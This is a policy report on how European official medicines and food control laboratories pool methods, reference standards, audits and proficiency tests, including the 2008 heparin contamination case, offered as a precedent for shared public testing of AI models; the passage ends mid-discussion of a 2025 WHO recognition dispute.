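# Official Control Laboratory Networks in Medicines and Food Safety as Precedents for Pooled AI Testing

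## What official control laboratories do, and why AI overseers look at them

An official control laboratory is a public laboratory that tests products for a government authority, independently of the companies that make or sell them. European states run such laboratories for medicines, food, animal feed and other goods. Their work is part of official control, the legal term for a public authority's checks that products and businesses comply with the law. Most of the laboratories are small next to the industries they check. Over several decades, they have partly made up for this by sharing test methods, dividing specialisms among themselves and accepting each other's results. Governments that want to test advanced AI models face a similar mismatch in size, which gives them a reason to study this pooling.

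### The company tests first

For both medicines and food, the company tests first and is legally responsible for the product. EU law requires a medicine manufacturer to test every batch against the limits approved for the product, and a named expert, the "qualified person", must certify the batch before sale. Food businesses have more freedom over how much they test, but they must withdraw products that turn out to be unsafe.

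The public laboratory then checks part of this output. For medicines, an Official Medicines Control Laboratory (OMCL) does this. The European Directorate for the Quality of Medicines & HealthCare (EDQM), in Strasbourg, coordinates the OMCLs of different countries. According to EDQM's brochure for the general public, *The European Network of Official Medicines Control Laboratories (OMCLs)*, the laboratories pick products by risk, at random or because of an emergency. However, authorities can have every batch of certain vaccines and blood products checked before it reaches the market.

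Companies also do much of the work on test methods. Milne (2025), in *EU OMCL network experience contributes to method implementation and reduced animal use*, describes how manufacturers and public laboratories divide this work for new vaccine tests. The manufacturer develops the test and validates it, which means showing with data that it measures the right thing accurately enough. The manufacturer then shares its protocols and critical reagents with the public laboratory, which must show that it can run the method properly on its own premises. Milne states that the OMCL does not aim to re-validate the method.

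This saves a lot of duplicated work, but if the company's method cannot detect some contaminant, an official laboratory that uses the same method will miss it too. OMCLs therefore develop some methods of their own. The Danish laboratory recently built a screen for semaglutide (the active ingredient of Ozempic) and similar drugs, and used it to identify what was in two products with unknown labelling.

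### From sample to legal consequence

The Danish Medicines Agency's *Annual OMCL Report 2025* (2026) describes each step a medicine goes through in Denmark's control system. The OMCL is a unit of the agency, with 34 of its roughly 650 employees. A database scores products for risk using factors such as the time since the last check, how much of the product Danes consume, patient complaints and earlier findings. Some samples come directly from the company and others from wholesalers. Danish law also lets the agency's inspectors take samples during an inspection and bring them to the laboratory.

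Inspectors can also ask for a test. In one recent case, they had found signs of non-compliance at a manufacturer, and the laboratory checked two of its products. Every measured result fell within the approved limits, but there was a problem in the documentation. Many chemical tests compare the sample with a solution of a reference standard, a material of known composition. For one of the products, the approved method prescribed too little solvent to dissolve the standard fully, so the solution was too weak. The data used to validate the method relied on that faulty solution. The manufacturer's own quality control laboratory had already changed the amount of solvent without the authorities' approval, but nobody had validated the new version, so the method needed to be validated again.

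In ordinary cases like this one, the laboratory sends its findings to the company that holds the licence, and the company corrects the problems. When a result might warrant a recall, the laboratory hands the case to another unit of the agency, which assesses the defect and considers whether a recall would leave Danish patients short of the medicine. For medicines that the EU licenses centrally, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) takes up the findings with the manufacturer.

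Some cases end in court. In the EDQM podcast episode *The OMCL Network*, Michael Wierer of EDQM describes a 2016 case in the German town of Bottrop, where a pharmacy preparing cancer medicines from concentrates diluted them far more than the prescriptions allowed and kept the financial gain. OMCLs analysed about 100 batches and found them underdosed, and the pharmacist went to prison for 12 years.

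Food samples are handled in a similar way. Suppose an inspector from the national or regional food authority takes pistachios from an importer's warehouse and sends them to a laboratory the authority has designated for this work. The laboratory tests them for aflatoxins, mould toxins that can cause liver cancer. Regulation (EU) 2017/625, the EU's general law on official controls, gives the importer a right to a second expert opinion at its own expense. As with medicines, the laboratory supplies the evidence and the authority decides what to do. If the nuts exceed the legal limit, the authority orders them off the market and can impose a penalty. When the risk reaches other countries, it warns their authorities through RASFF, the EU's Rapid Alert System for Food and Feed.

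The medicines and food control systems overlap on products such as dietary supplements, which are legally food but sometimes contain undeclared drugs. In a 2025 project with the country's food administration, the Danish OMCL screened 24 sleep supplements for undeclared ingredients such as melatonin and found none.

### The medicines network

Almost every European country had an OMCL long before the network existed, and each laboratory worked alone. Wierer ran one in Münster, with a huge list of German products to control. He and his colleagues abroad noticed that many of the same medicines were also sold in neighbouring countries and tested by public laboratories there. In 1994 the European Commission and the secretariat of the European Pharmacopoeia (the official collection of quality standards for medicines) invited the laboratories' scientists to Strasbourg and set up what is now the General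 European OMCL Network (GEON).

At first the scientists wanted only to know each other's working methods, to be able to rely on each other's results, and to have common databases and a secure way to exchange data. Even this took some arguing. Wierer remembers "numerous tough discussions" with a French colleague about which method to use in a joint study of a single antibiotic.

EDQM acts as the network's secretariat. It is part of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU and has more members, which is partly why the network extends well beyond the EU. The European Commission and the Council of Europe jointly fund the network's activities (EDQM, 2024). The laboratories remain national institutions, and each country's medicines authority nominates its own. EDQM agrees the yearly work programmes with the national authorities, and with the EMA where it is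 involved.

The network had about 69 laboratories in 2025. Sources differ slightly on the number of countries. *赴挪威參加「歐洲總體官方藥品管制實驗室(OMCL)年會暨歐盟生物藥品批次放行(OCABR)網絡年會」* (鄧 and 侯, 2025), a Taiwanese delegation's report on that year's annual meeting in Oslo, gives 43 in the summary and 44 in the main text, although the main text lists 35 full members and 8 associate members, which adds up to 43.

According to the same report, all members of the network can attend a general session once a year. Between sessions, an Advisory Group of eight, whom the members elect for four-year terms, meets twice a year and helps run the network. It also reviews applications to join, considering each applicant's conflicts of interest, impartiality, confidentiality, ability to do the tests, and how much testing it passes on to others. If in doubt, the group can ask EDQM to organise an audit.

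Joining can be slow. Türkiye had belonged to the pharmacopoeia convention since 1993, but its laboratory applied only in 2022 and became a full member in August 2024, according to EDQM's *OMCL Network welcomes Türkiye as a full member* (2024). Membership can also expand one field at a time. Taiwan's laboratory for biological medicines became an associate member in 2018, and its chemical laboratory gained the same recognition after an audit in 2024.

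EDQM's *OMCL*, the network's official description, distinguishes two levels of cooperation. All countries in the pharmacopoeia convention, including observers, can take part in training, quality assurance, general market studies and proficiency tests, in which laboratories test the same material and compare results. Only EU and European Economic Area countries can take part in the other three programmes: the testing of centrally licensed medicines, the surveillance of medicines that several national agencies have licensed together, and batch release. Those three feed directly into regulatory decisions under EU law, so the division roughly follows where that law applies.

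### Why one laboratory accepts another's result

This pooling would save little if every country repeated the tests. Mutual recognition is the duty or agreement to accept another authority's result without repeating the test, and it comes first in EDQM's list of the network's goals. It is strongest in batch release, where, according to Milne, a member state may require the official check but must recognise the result if another member state has already done it. The wider network sets out its own rules on recognising test results in an annex to its terms of reference.

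A laboratory that relies on another laboratory's test instead of running its own needs some reason to trust the result. That trust rests partly on accreditation, a formal finding by an independent body that a laboratory is competent to carry out particular tests, not a general certificate of quality. Accreditation bodies apply the ISO/IEC 17025 standard, which covers matters such as staff competence, calibrated equipment, valid methods and impartiality. The Danish OMCL has been accredited since 1995 to test medicines and their active ingredients by a defined list of methods. The network adds proficiency tests and audits by experts from other OMCLs.

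### The food system

Food laboratories form a separate hierarchy for each field, such as pesticide residues or a particular animal disease. The European Commission designates a European Union reference laboratory (EURL) at the top of each hierarchy to lead on methods, training and proficiency tests. Each member state has a national reference laboratory (NRL) that links the EURL with the country's official laboratories, which test most of the samples. EU law generally requires the official laboratories to hold ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation, the same basic proof of competence as in medicines.

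The specialist communities can be quite small. Testing for animal proteins in feed, for example, is a field that exists largely because of mad cow disease. The 2026 workshop of its EURL, held in Belgrade, drew 40 experts from 28 countries, according to the Institute of Veterinary Medicine of Serbia (2026).

### The problem for AI oversight

The companies that develop the most capable AI models have nearly everything a tester needs. They have the models, including unreleased versions, and the computing power to run a test thousands of times. They also employ most of the people who know how to design an AI evaluation (a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do). An official medicines control laboratory (OMCL) can at least get tablets from a wholesaler and store them, but a public AI tester usually needs the developer's cooperation to get more access to a model than a customer has.

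Many public authorities, most of them small, are responsible for the same few AI models. A model sold in Denmark is also sold in Portugal, and both countries have reason to check whether it would help someone attack a power grid. Few of them could hire specialists in cyber security, biology and all the other fields involved. If each authority tests alone, they will repeat the easy tests many times and leave some of the hard ones undone. This is much like the situation that Wierer and his colleagues noticed before 1994, and public AI testers have begun to run joint tests of their own. The similarity in how the work is organised does not settle whether a network can test an AI model the way it tests a tablet.

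### Three meanings of "matching capacity"

Whether a public network could match the companies depends on what "match" means, and people use it for at least three different things.

Medicines laboratories run far fewer tests than the companies do. Manufacturers test every batch, while the Danish OMCL called in 229 finished products in all of 2025. EDQM's *The European Network of Official Medicines Control Laboratories*, part of its annual report for 2023, counts roughly 1,300 testing projects completed across the network that year on medicines that several national agencies had licensed together. Another 45 items were on the list for centrally licensed medicines. These tests cover only a sample of a very large market, and the system does not depend on their covering more.

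A second meaning is the ability to repeat any test on which a licence, a recall or a prosecution depends. This takes the right method, equipment and people, but not large numbers of them. Pooling helps most here, because a small country does not need to be able to do the test itself as long as some laboratory in the network can and the country accepts the result. For vaccine batch release, Milne recommends at least two competent laboratories, so that work can continue if one drops out.

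Finally, matching can mean finding what the company missed. This is the hardest to judge, because counting tests doesn't measure it. In Denmark, 61.8% of the checks in 2025 found at least one fault, but none of the faults came from the laboratory analyses. Most were in the labelling, and the next largest group was in the documentation. Of the network's 2023 projects on jointly licensed medicines, 3.4% had a result outside the approved limits.

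Low figures like these could mean that manufacturers test carefully, perhaps partly because they know that somebody may check. They could also mean that official laboratories mostly use the companies' methods to look where the companies have already looked. The figures alone cannot show which explanation is right. The Danish solvent case does not settle it either, since the manufacturer's laboratory had already noticed the fault but had not got approval for its fix. The distinction matters for AI because a public tester could reproduce every dangerous-capability result that a developer reports and still know nothing about a behaviour that neither of them thought to test.

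## Shared test methods and reference standards in the European Pharmacopoeia

Two laboratories can rely on each other's results only if they measure the same property in the same way. European medicines laboratories get most of their common methods from the European Pharmacopoeia, which EDQM publishes. Its core texts are monographs, each setting the tests and limits for one substance or product. EDQM also supplies the reference standards that many of these tests need. Issue 12.3 of the pharmacopoeia took effect in 39 European countries on 1 July 2026, according to EDQM (2026).

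### Inside a monograph

Heparin sodium is a blood thinner, used since the 1930s, that manufacturers extract mainly from pig intestines. It is a mixture of sugar chains of different lengths, so chemists cannot define it by a single formula. The European Pharmacopoeia's *Heparin sodium* (2010) shows how a monograph deals with this. Later editions have replaced that version, but monographs still have the same basic parts.

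The text opens with a definition, which includes the permitted animal sources and a minimum potency of 180 International Units per milligram. Identification tests then establish that the powder is heparin. It must contain sodium, delay the clotting of sheep plasma, and resemble an official heparin sample in two instrumental tests. One, nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), gives a pattern of signals that depends on how a molecule's atoms are arranged. The other, liquid chromatography, separates the parts of a mixture by how long they take to pass through a column.

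The purity tests limit what else the powder may contain. The main ones were:

| Test | Limit |
|---|---|
| Protein | at most 0.5% |
| Dermatan sulfate and chondroitin sulfate (natural relatives of heparin) | at most 2.0% together |
| Any other related impurity | no detectable peak |
| Sodium | 9.5% to 12.5% |
| Heavy metals | at most 30 parts per million |
| Weight lost on drying | at most 8.0% |

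For the two limits on related substances, the chemist first breaks down the heparin in the sample with acid and sodium nitrite, then runs what remains through the column. The chemist must also run reference solutions to show that the treatment has removed the heparin peak and that the equipment can separate the likely impurities from one another. If either check fails, the result is invalid.

Finally, the assay measures strength. The estimated potency must be between 90% and 111% of the figure on the label. The range is this wide partly because laboratories cannot measure clotting, a biological reaction, as precisely as they can measure weight.

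### Who writes the rules

In *European Pharmacopoeia, Reference Standards & Certificate of Suitability*, EDQM describes monographs as "legally binding quality standards". EU medicines law applies them to every substance they cover, so a manufacturer whose heparin fails one of the tests cannot use its own looser limits as a defence.

Industry helps write these rules. The European Pharmacopoeia Commission, in which the member countries vote, appointed or reappointed more than a thousand experts and chairs for 2025 to 2028. They come from companies as well as national authorities, universities and research organisations, according to EDQM's *Congratulations to appointed Experts and Chairs*. Drafts then appear in the online journal Pharmeuropa, where anyone can comment, including the companies that will have to comply. The issue released on 5 January 2026 took comments until 31 March.

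The Commission adopted 81 texts in November 2025, seven of them new monographs. EDQM scheduled them for Issue 13.1, to take effect on 1 January 2027, more than 13 months after the vote. Part of the delay is deliberate, because EDQM extended the period between publication and legal effect from six months to nine to give users more time to prepare (*Ph. Eur. publication schedule evolves to better meet users' needs*, 2025).

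Workable tests would be hard to write without the companies' knowledge of their own products, but an official method that relies on that knowledge can also miss what the companies overlook.

### How a reference standard gets its value

Besides a written method, laboratories often need the same material to compare their samples with. EDQM's *Purpose and Use* describes how such material becomes a reference standard. EDQM selects a batch of candidate material and characterises it in its own laboratory, sometimes with the help of an international study. The Pharmacopoeia Commission then adopts the standard, and EDQM distributes it.

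A laboratory can assign the content of a pure chemical by measuring its water, solvents and impurities and subtracting them from 100%. To assign the potency of a biological medicine, it has to compare the medicine with another standard in a test of what the medicine does. EDQM and the British medicines regulator jointly established a European standard and a World Health Organization standard for golimumab, an antibody that suppresses the immune system. 鄧 and 侯 report that the activities of the two standards matched.

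Each standard also has a stated purpose. A heparin sample that is suitable as a reference for NMR spectra may have no assigned content, so a laboratory cannot assume that it will also work for measuring quantity.

According to EDQM's *Quality & use of medicines*, the collection held 3,171 reference standards in 2023, and EDQM shipped them directly to 135 countries. That year, 27 OMCLs enrolled in studies to establish standards. Laboratories use up the material, so much of the work is replacing it. In December 2025, EDQM released 5 new standards and 16 replacement batches. Sometimes a standard is no longer needed because a revised monograph drops the test that used it.

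### One assay in numbers

The Swiss OMCL analyses about 800 batches of immunoglobulin (antibodies from donated blood) a year, and one of the things it measures is total protein. It used to do this with a chemical colour reaction. When its staff looked at the results for a control sample from 2018 to 2024, they found that these rose and fell with the seasons, possibly because of the humidity in the laboratory. The laboratory therefore switched to liquid chromatography in January 2025. The new method compares the size of the sample's peak with that of a standard:

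**Sample content = (sample response ÷ standard response) × assigned content of the standard**

Suppose the standard contains 50.0 grams of protein per litre and gives a peak of 2,000 units. A sample prepared in the same way gives 1,760 units. The sample's content is then 1,760 ÷ 2,000 × 50.0, or 44.0 grams per litre. If the approved range is 45.0 to 55.0, the batch fails.

Suppose that 5% of the standard did not dissolve, much as in the Danish solvent case. Its peak shrinks to 1,900 units, and the same sample appears to contain 46.3 grams per litre, so the bad batch passes. If every laboratory follows the same faulty instructions, they will all get the same wrong result.

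The calculation also depends on the sample and the standard being the same kind of substance. The instrument measures only a response, so the chemist has to know which substance is causing it. Albumin, another blood protein, absorbs much less ultraviolet light than immunoglobulin, so the Swiss laboratory needed a separate standard for each.

### Replacing a test on guinea pigs

Before a whole network can use a method, somebody has to show that different laboratories get similar results with it. For biological medicines, the Biological Standardisation Programme does this. The European Commission and the Council of Europe jointly fund the programme under a 1991 contract, and its steering committee includes regulators, OMCLs and manufacturers. According to EDQM's *Who Can Participate*, study leaders usually come from OMCLs, and manufacturers may be invited to take part in the testing.

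One of its longest projects, BSP136, concerned tetanus vaccine. The vaccine contains tetanus toxin that the manufacturer has made harmless, and a safety test must show that no active toxin is left. In the standard test described by EDQM (2022), a laboratory injects the purified material into five guinea pigs and watches them for 21 days. The material passes if none of them shows symptoms of tetanus.

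The proposed alternative, BINACLE (for "binding and cleavage"), copies what the toxin does in the body. One part of the toxin attaches to a nerve cell, and another part enters the cell and cuts a protein the cell needs to release chemical signals. In the test, any toxin in the sample first binds to receptors on a plastic plate. The chemist then releases the cutting part and moves it to a second plate coated with the nerve protein, where an antibody shows whether any has been cut.

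Projects in the programme have three phases:

1. **Preparation.** For BSP136, researchers at the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, Germany's federal institute for vaccines, wrote a detailed protocol, tested the samples in advance and provided special materials, according to the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut (2016).
2. **A first joint study with a common procedure.** The participating laboratories could detect small amounts of toxin, but their results varied a lot.
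3. **A second joint study with an improved procedure.** This time the detection limit was uniform across laboratories and close to the estimated limit of the animal test. The results also varied much less.

The improvement between the two studies is good evidence that a shared written method needs practical trials, since even specialists following the same procedure had got quite different results. But the whole project took almost ten years. EDQM's *Publication of two BSP studies on the BINACLE method* (2024) made the full procedure public and described the method as having "potential" as an alternative to the animal test.

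The guinea-pig test is still some way from being replaced. *Ganglioside Binding Assay*, a paper from October 2025, still described it as part of standard international practice. The next month, *Cell-based assay for tetanus toxin* (Stickings, 2025) presented another possible replacement, which the British regulator was still developing.

### How contaminated heparin passed

In November 2007, staff at a children's hospital in St. Louis noticed serious reactions in patients receiving heparin. More cases followed in January, and the manufacturer Baxter began recalling its heparin products. In March 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) identified a contaminant in the heparin as oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS), a chemically altered relative of heparin. OSCS could trigger a severe allergic-type reaction with a dangerous fall in blood pressure.

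*Analysis and characterization of heparin impurities* (Beni, Limtiaco and Larive, 2010) links the contaminated heparin to more than 200 deaths worldwide, but that number is uncertain. The European Medicines Agency's *CHMP assessment report for medicinal products containing or derived from heparin* (2008) found it unclear how many of the reported US deaths the reactions had caused, and none of the cases reported in Germany was fatal. The contamination was substantial, with OSCS making up 21% of the US product and 17% of the German one.

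The official tests missed OSCS because they measured heparin's strength by how well it slowed clotting, which OSCS also does. According to Pharmaceutical Technology's *Inside USP* (2009), the sheep plasma used in the test contains heparin cofactor II, a protein through which OSCS strongly blocks one of the main clotting factors. A contaminated batch could therefore reach the required potency even though part of the response used in the calculation above came from OSCS.

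As far as chemists know, OSCS does not occur in animals, so Beni and colleagues conclude that somebody added it on purpose. Whoever added it may well have chosen it because it would pass a published potency test, although the chemistry alone cannot prove this.

Regulators responded quickly. The FDA published screening methods on 6 March, about two weeks before it announced what the contaminant was. By the end of May, manufacturers supplying most EU countries were using heparin tested by NMR, voluntarily or at the authorities' request. The European Pharmacopoeia Commission adopted revised monographs in June, to take effect on 1 August, according to Pharmaceutical Technology (2008).

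Even with better tests, regulators still had to decide what to do with the contaminated stock. Some batches of enoxaparin, a drug made from heparin, contained up to 7% OSCS. The EMA judged that withdrawing all of them would cause severe shortages and put patients' lives at risk. It let member states that needed the supply release these batches for injection under the skin, with a warning not to inject them into blood vessels.

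By 2010, the European monograph had two ways of detecting OSCS. OSCS gives an NMR signal in a range where the monograph allows no large unidentified signals, and it remains after the acid treatment and appears in chromatography as a peak the monograph prohibits. The contaminant also became part of an official reference standard, which laboratories use to check that their equipment can detect it. The monograph still included the sheep-plasma test for identification, but a sample could no longer pass based only on its effect on clotting. In the United States, the pharmacopoeia's scientists proposed replacing the sheep-plasma potency test with one that uses purified ingredients.

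### What a common method costs

The main benefit of a pharmacopoeia is that a small laboratory can check a drug such as heparin with methods and reference materials that others have already developed. If its result differs from the manufacturer's, both can repeat the same test and look for the mistake.

A shared method helps much less with finding problems the company missed. Before the heparin revision, a second laboratory could have repeated the clotting test perfectly and still passed the contaminated heparin. Doctors found the problem from its effects on patients. In 2018, routine tests also missed cancer-causing nitrosamines in the blood-pressure drug valsartan. Beni and colleagues recommend adding methods that work on different principles from the official ones, so that if one test misses a substance, another is more likely to detect it.

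Revision is often slow, even when nobody doubts that a test should be removed. In June 2021, the Pharmacopoeia Commission committed to replacing a rabbit test for fever-causing substances, which appeared in 59 texts. It adopted the revised texts three years later, as World Pharma Today reports, and the rabbit test remained in the pharmacopoeia until January 2026. The heparin revision took a few months, so the procedure can be faster in an emergency. Otherwise, it has to allow time for laboratory studies, for public comment and for companies to change their equipment.

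Publishing the tests also lets dishonest suppliers see exactly what they have to evade, a weakness that public AI benchmarks share. New forms of cheating usually lead to new tests in the pharmacopoeia. In October 2025, for instance, EDQM (2025) announced a method for measuring two toxic glycols after continuing reports of contaminated children's syrups. Keeping the tests secret would make cheating harder, but honest manufacturers need to know them to check their products before sale.

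## Audits and proficiency tests that let laboratories accept each other's results

A laboratory with a faulty balance or a badly trained analyst can get a wrong result even when it follows the best monograph. An authority in Lisbon that wants to use a result from Zagreb therefore needs evidence of how the Zagreb laboratory works. It can check whether other medicines laboratories have audited that laboratory, whether a national body has accredited it, and how it has done in proficiency tests.

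### A mutual joint audit, step by step

The network started a common quality programme in 1997 because its members were exchanging more and more results, according to EDQM's *Quality management (QM) programme*. The programme began with advisory visits, in which colleagues help a laboratory set up or improve its quality system. The first trial audits took place in 2000, according to *參加「2024 年歐洲總體官方藥品管制實驗室(OMCL)暨歐盟生物藥品官方批次放行(OCABR)網絡年會」* (許, 岳 and 范, 2024), a Taiwanese delegation's report on the network's 2024 annual meeting.

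In a mutual joint audit (MJA), experts from other OMCLs check whether a laboratory meets ISO/IEC 17025, the network's quality guidelines and the European Pharmacopoeia. The guidelines add detail for medicines laboratories, such as how to show that a balance works properly or how to verify a result outside the approved limits. They are not legally binding, but a laboratory that departs from them must justify doing so.

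A laboratory requests its next audit when the attestation (certificate) from its last audit is about to expire. The European co-operation for Accreditation (EA), the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, describes the rest of the procedure in a guide written with EDQM (EA, 2023).

The audit team consists of a coordinator from EDQM, who also works as an auditor, and auditors from the network's laboratories. The number of auditors depends on how much of the laboratory's work they examine. The visit usually takes three days. After an opening meeting, the auditors spend two days examining the management system and the technical work in parallel. On the third day they list the non-conformities (points on which the laboratory falls short), draft the report and present it at a closing meeting.

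Suppose the auditors find that an analyst uses a technique only once a year, and that nobody checks whether she can still do it. Within a week of the audit, the laboratory receives a form describing this non-conformity. It has four weeks to propose a remedy, such as a practice sample before each use, and the responsible auditor must approve it. The laboratory then carries out the remedy, typically within eight months. EDQM issues the attestation only after the laboratory has remedied every non-conformity.

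The audit results in a one-page document. EDQM's *OMCL Network Quality Management System Attestation* (2026) for the Croatian medicines agency names the two departments the auditors visited, one physico-chemical and one biological. It declares that the laboratory "has satisfactorily implemented a Quality Management System" in line with the standard, the pharmacopoeia and the network's rules. EDQM is judging how the laboratory works, not any particular test result.

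An attestation lasts four years, after which the laboratory needs reassessment. Renewals have often come late. 許 and colleagues report that laboratories frequently kept using the MJA logo after their attestation expired, and that the gap averaged nine months between 2015 and 2023. The four years ran from the date of the attestation, and that date depended on how long the corrections took. In 2024 EDQM proposed counting from the closing meeting instead. It also proposed cutting the time for corrections from eight months to six and letting laboratories request the next audit a year before expiry instead of six months.

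At least one of these changes seems to have taken effect. EDQM issued the Croatian attestation on 9 April 2026, but it expires on 24 September 2029, which would fit a four-year validity period starting from a closing meeting in September 2025. A laboratory that takes longer to make its corrections now loses part of its validity period, so it has a reason to make them quickly.

EDQM counts 239 MJAs and 52 advisory visits from the programme's start in 1997 to the end of 2023. Sixteen of the audits took place in 2023, 15 of them full reassessments. The reference numbers on later attestations, such as 09/24 for Austria and 12/25 for Croatia, suggest at least nine more audits in 2024 and twelve in 2025. That would bring the total to at least 260 audits.

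In 2020, during the pandemic, the network carried out 9 of its 12 audits remotely. On-site audits returned in June 2022, but audits can still be partly or fully remote. Remote audits save travel, but an auditor on a video call can more easily miss something that staff did not think to show.

The auditors' main advantage is that they do the same work in their own laboratories and know where it tends to go wrong. They are also colleagues of the people they audit, and somebody from the audited laboratory may later audit theirs, which could make them more lenient. However, they would also suffer if they passed a bad laboratory, because their own authorities may have to rely on its results.

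### What national accreditation adds

Accreditation bodies are outside this circle. Each EU country has a single national accreditation body, which accredits organisations in many fields and must be independent and non-profit. Accreditation bodies from other countries regularly evaluate it. EA's *Annual Report 2025* explains that EU law requires national authorities to treat accreditations from any body that has passed this evaluation as equivalent, and to accept the attestations of the organisations it has accredited.

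An accreditation covers only the activities listed in its scope. EA has objected to EU laws that automatically extend an accreditation granted under one law to the purposes of another, because nobody has assessed the organisation against the additional requirements. Since 2006, part of the Danish OMCL's accreditation has been "flexible". Flexible accreditation generally lets a laboratory add or change methods of a kind it has already mastered without a new assessment each time.

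Both routes use ISO/IEC 17025, but an accreditation assessor may check compliance with the pharmacopoeia and the network's guidelines less closely than an MJA team would. EDQM strongly encourages accreditation bodies to use the guidelines, and EA supports this, but how thoroughly assessors use them probably varies between countries.

On the other hand, outsiders sometimes question things that people in the network take for granted. 許 and colleagues describe an OMCL whose accreditation assessor asked why it had not fully validated a pharmacopoeia method before using it. The laboratory explained how the pharmacopoeia's experts validate a method before publication and said that users then only have to show that the method works with their own equipment. The assessor accepted this, though the question was reasonable given the heparin case.

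A laboratory can choose either route, and many use both. The Danish OMCL had been accredited for 16 years when it received its first MJA attestation in 2011. To avoid two separate audits, a laboratory can ask for a joint audit, in which the national body and EDQM visit together and, where possible, write one report. Each still makes its own decision, and where their deadlines for corrections differ, the stricter one applies. Denmark's latest MJA, in 2023, was a joint audit, according to the Danish Medicines Agency.

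### How a proficiency test works

An audit shows whether a laboratory works in a way that should produce correct results. A proficiency test checks whether its results are correct, using a sample for which the participants don't know the right answer. By May 2024, EDQM had organised 244 of these tests for medicines (135 in chemistry and 109 in biology). OMCLs take part for free, and other laboratories can pay to join.

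When the result is a number, the organiser can turn it into a z-score:

**z = (x − X) / s**

Here x is the laboratory's result and X is the assigned value, the organiser's best estimate of the right answer. The standard deviation for assessment, s, is the spread the organiser considers acceptable. By the usual convention, a z-score from −2 to 2 is satisfactory. A score more than 2 but less than 3 from zero, in either direction, is questionable, and a score 3 or more from zero is unsatisfactory.

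Suppose the sample is an immunoglobulin solution with an assigned value of 50.0 grams of protein per litre, and s is 1.5. A laboratory that reports 51.8 has a z-score of (51.8 − 50.0) / 1.5 = 1.2 and passes. Another that reports 45.2 has a z-score of (45.2 − 50.0) / 1.5 = −3.2 and fails.

The outcome depends a lot on s. If the organiser had set s at 3.0, the laboratory that reported 45.2 would have scored −1.6 and passed. Pass rates from different studies are therefore not directly comparable, since a high rate can result from good laboratories, an easy sample or generous limits.

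The assigned value can also cause problems, because organisers sometimes take it from the participants' own results. In a recent exercise, 28 OMCLs had to identify an unknown tablet. The Danish laboratory correctly identified it as the antibiotic doxycycline and also measured the amount, which EDQM judged by whether it was within 10% of the consensus value. This method works well when laboratories' mistakes are independent, but if most laboratories make the same mistake, the consensus value will be wrong and a laboratory with the right answer may fail.

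In the first study, in 1994, laboratories measured how much ultraviolet light a sample absorbed. Only 27 of the 41 laboratories had satisfactory z-scores, so the laboratories had good reason to check each other's work before relying on it.

### The results for 2024

At the 2025 meeting in Oslo, EDQM presented the previous year's biological studies, which 鄧 and 侯 report as follows:

| Test | Satisfactory | Share |
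|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis C virus | 23 of 24 | 96% |
| Hepatitis A virus | 21 of 22 | 96% |
| Parvovirus B19 | 21 of 23 | 91% |
| Total protein in immunoglobulin | 17 of 21 | 81% |
| Prekallikrein activator in albumin | 20 of 27 | 74% |

The virus tests check donated blood plasma for viral genetic material. Laboratories have a lot of practice with them, since EDQM repeats the hepatitis C and parvovirus studies every year. Even so, the organisers excluded one type of parvovirus from the scoring because of unexpected differences in the data.

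Prekallikrein activator is an impurity in albumin that can make a patient's blood pressure fall. All the participants measured it with the same kind of colour reaction, but reaction times ranged from 10 to 60 minutes. About two thirds used the 10 minutes given in the pharmacopoeia. Most, but not all, bought their main ingredients ready-made. These differences may explain some of the unsatisfactory results.

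Chance alone probably doesn't explain the seven unsatisfactory results. If laboratories' errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, about 5% of competent laboratories will score outside the range of −2 to 2 by chance. That would be one or two of the 27 participants, assuming EDQM used the usual bounds. Results were satisfactory for 14 of the 18 official laboratories and 6 of the 9 other participants, but nine is far too few for a meaningful comparison.

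The year before, only 8 of 15 laboratories had satisfactory results for the potency of seasonal influenza vaccine, or 12 counting those whose repeated measurements varied somewhat more than they should. But 24 of 25 succeeded in measuring the potency of factor VIII, a blood-clotting protein, so biological activity is not always hard to measure consistently.

### What a miss means for trust

A quarter of laboratories can miss a target without a quarter of their decisions about medicines being wrong, because a z-score measures the distance from the assigned value, while a decision about a batch depends on the distance from the legal limit. If the laboratory that measured 45.2 instead of 50.0 always reads 4.8 grams too low, and the approved range is 45.0 to 55.0, it would still pass a typical batch of 50.0. It would wrongly reject a batch of 48.0, which it would measure as 43.2, and wrongly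 accept one of 57.0, which it would measure as 52.2.

Wrong rejections are much easier to discover than wrong passes. The manufacturer has its own passing result and a reason to complain, so both sides will look for the mistake. When an official laboratory wrongly passes a batch that the manufacturer has also passed, the two results agree and nobody has a reason to check again.

Failing a proficiency test is useful if the laboratory then corrects its errors, because the test exposes them before they affect a real decision. In 2025 the Danish OMCL's results in EDQM's studies were all satisfactory, but it failed a separate comparison on particle contamination. It investigated and then obtained an acceptable result. Laboratories should respond to failures this way, although a second attempt is weaker evidence than a first because the laboratory already knows it has a problem.

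Proficiency tests may also overstate how well laboratories perform in everyday work, because participants usually know that the sample is a test and can give it to their best analyst.

Given the 2024 results, trust should depend on the test as well as the laboratory. An authority has good grounds to accept almost any participant's hepatitis C result, but before accepting a result for prekallikrein activator, it should check how that laboratory performed and, if the laboratory failed, what it changed. The same would apply to public AI testers, since an institute that is good at testing models for cyber attack skills may be poor at testing them for biological risks.

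An authority cannot always choose which laboratories' results to accept, because it must accept other member states' batch release certificates for vaccines and blood products. This makes it more important for the network to find weak laboratories and help them improve.

### The dispute of 2025

For years, the network had a policy of treating national accreditation and an MJA as equivalent. In 2025 the World Health Organization's (WHO) view of that policy became a problem. WHO keeps a list of medicines regulators that meet its standards, so that other countries can rely on their decisions instead of repeating the work. In 2024 it listed the European regulatory network, which consists of the European Commission, the EMA and the national authorities of 30 countries.

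The secretariat of a benchmarking programme for European medicines agencies handles contact with WHO. According to 鄧 and 侯, it told the laboratories in Oslo that WHO did not consider national accreditation enough for full recognition. WHO accepts laboratories that it has approved or contracted, and those with an MJA attestation. The secretariat argued that accreditation does not necessarily cover the European Pharmacopoeia and the network's guidelines.

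Of the 51 Official Medicines Control Laboratories (OMCLs) in the EU and the European Economic Area, 17 had national accreditation but no valid Mutual Joint Audit (MJA) attestation. An earlier proposal would have required every OMCL to undergo at least one MJA. The secretariat wanted a way to meet WHO's standards before the next five-yearly assessment, so that the European network would stay on WHO's list.

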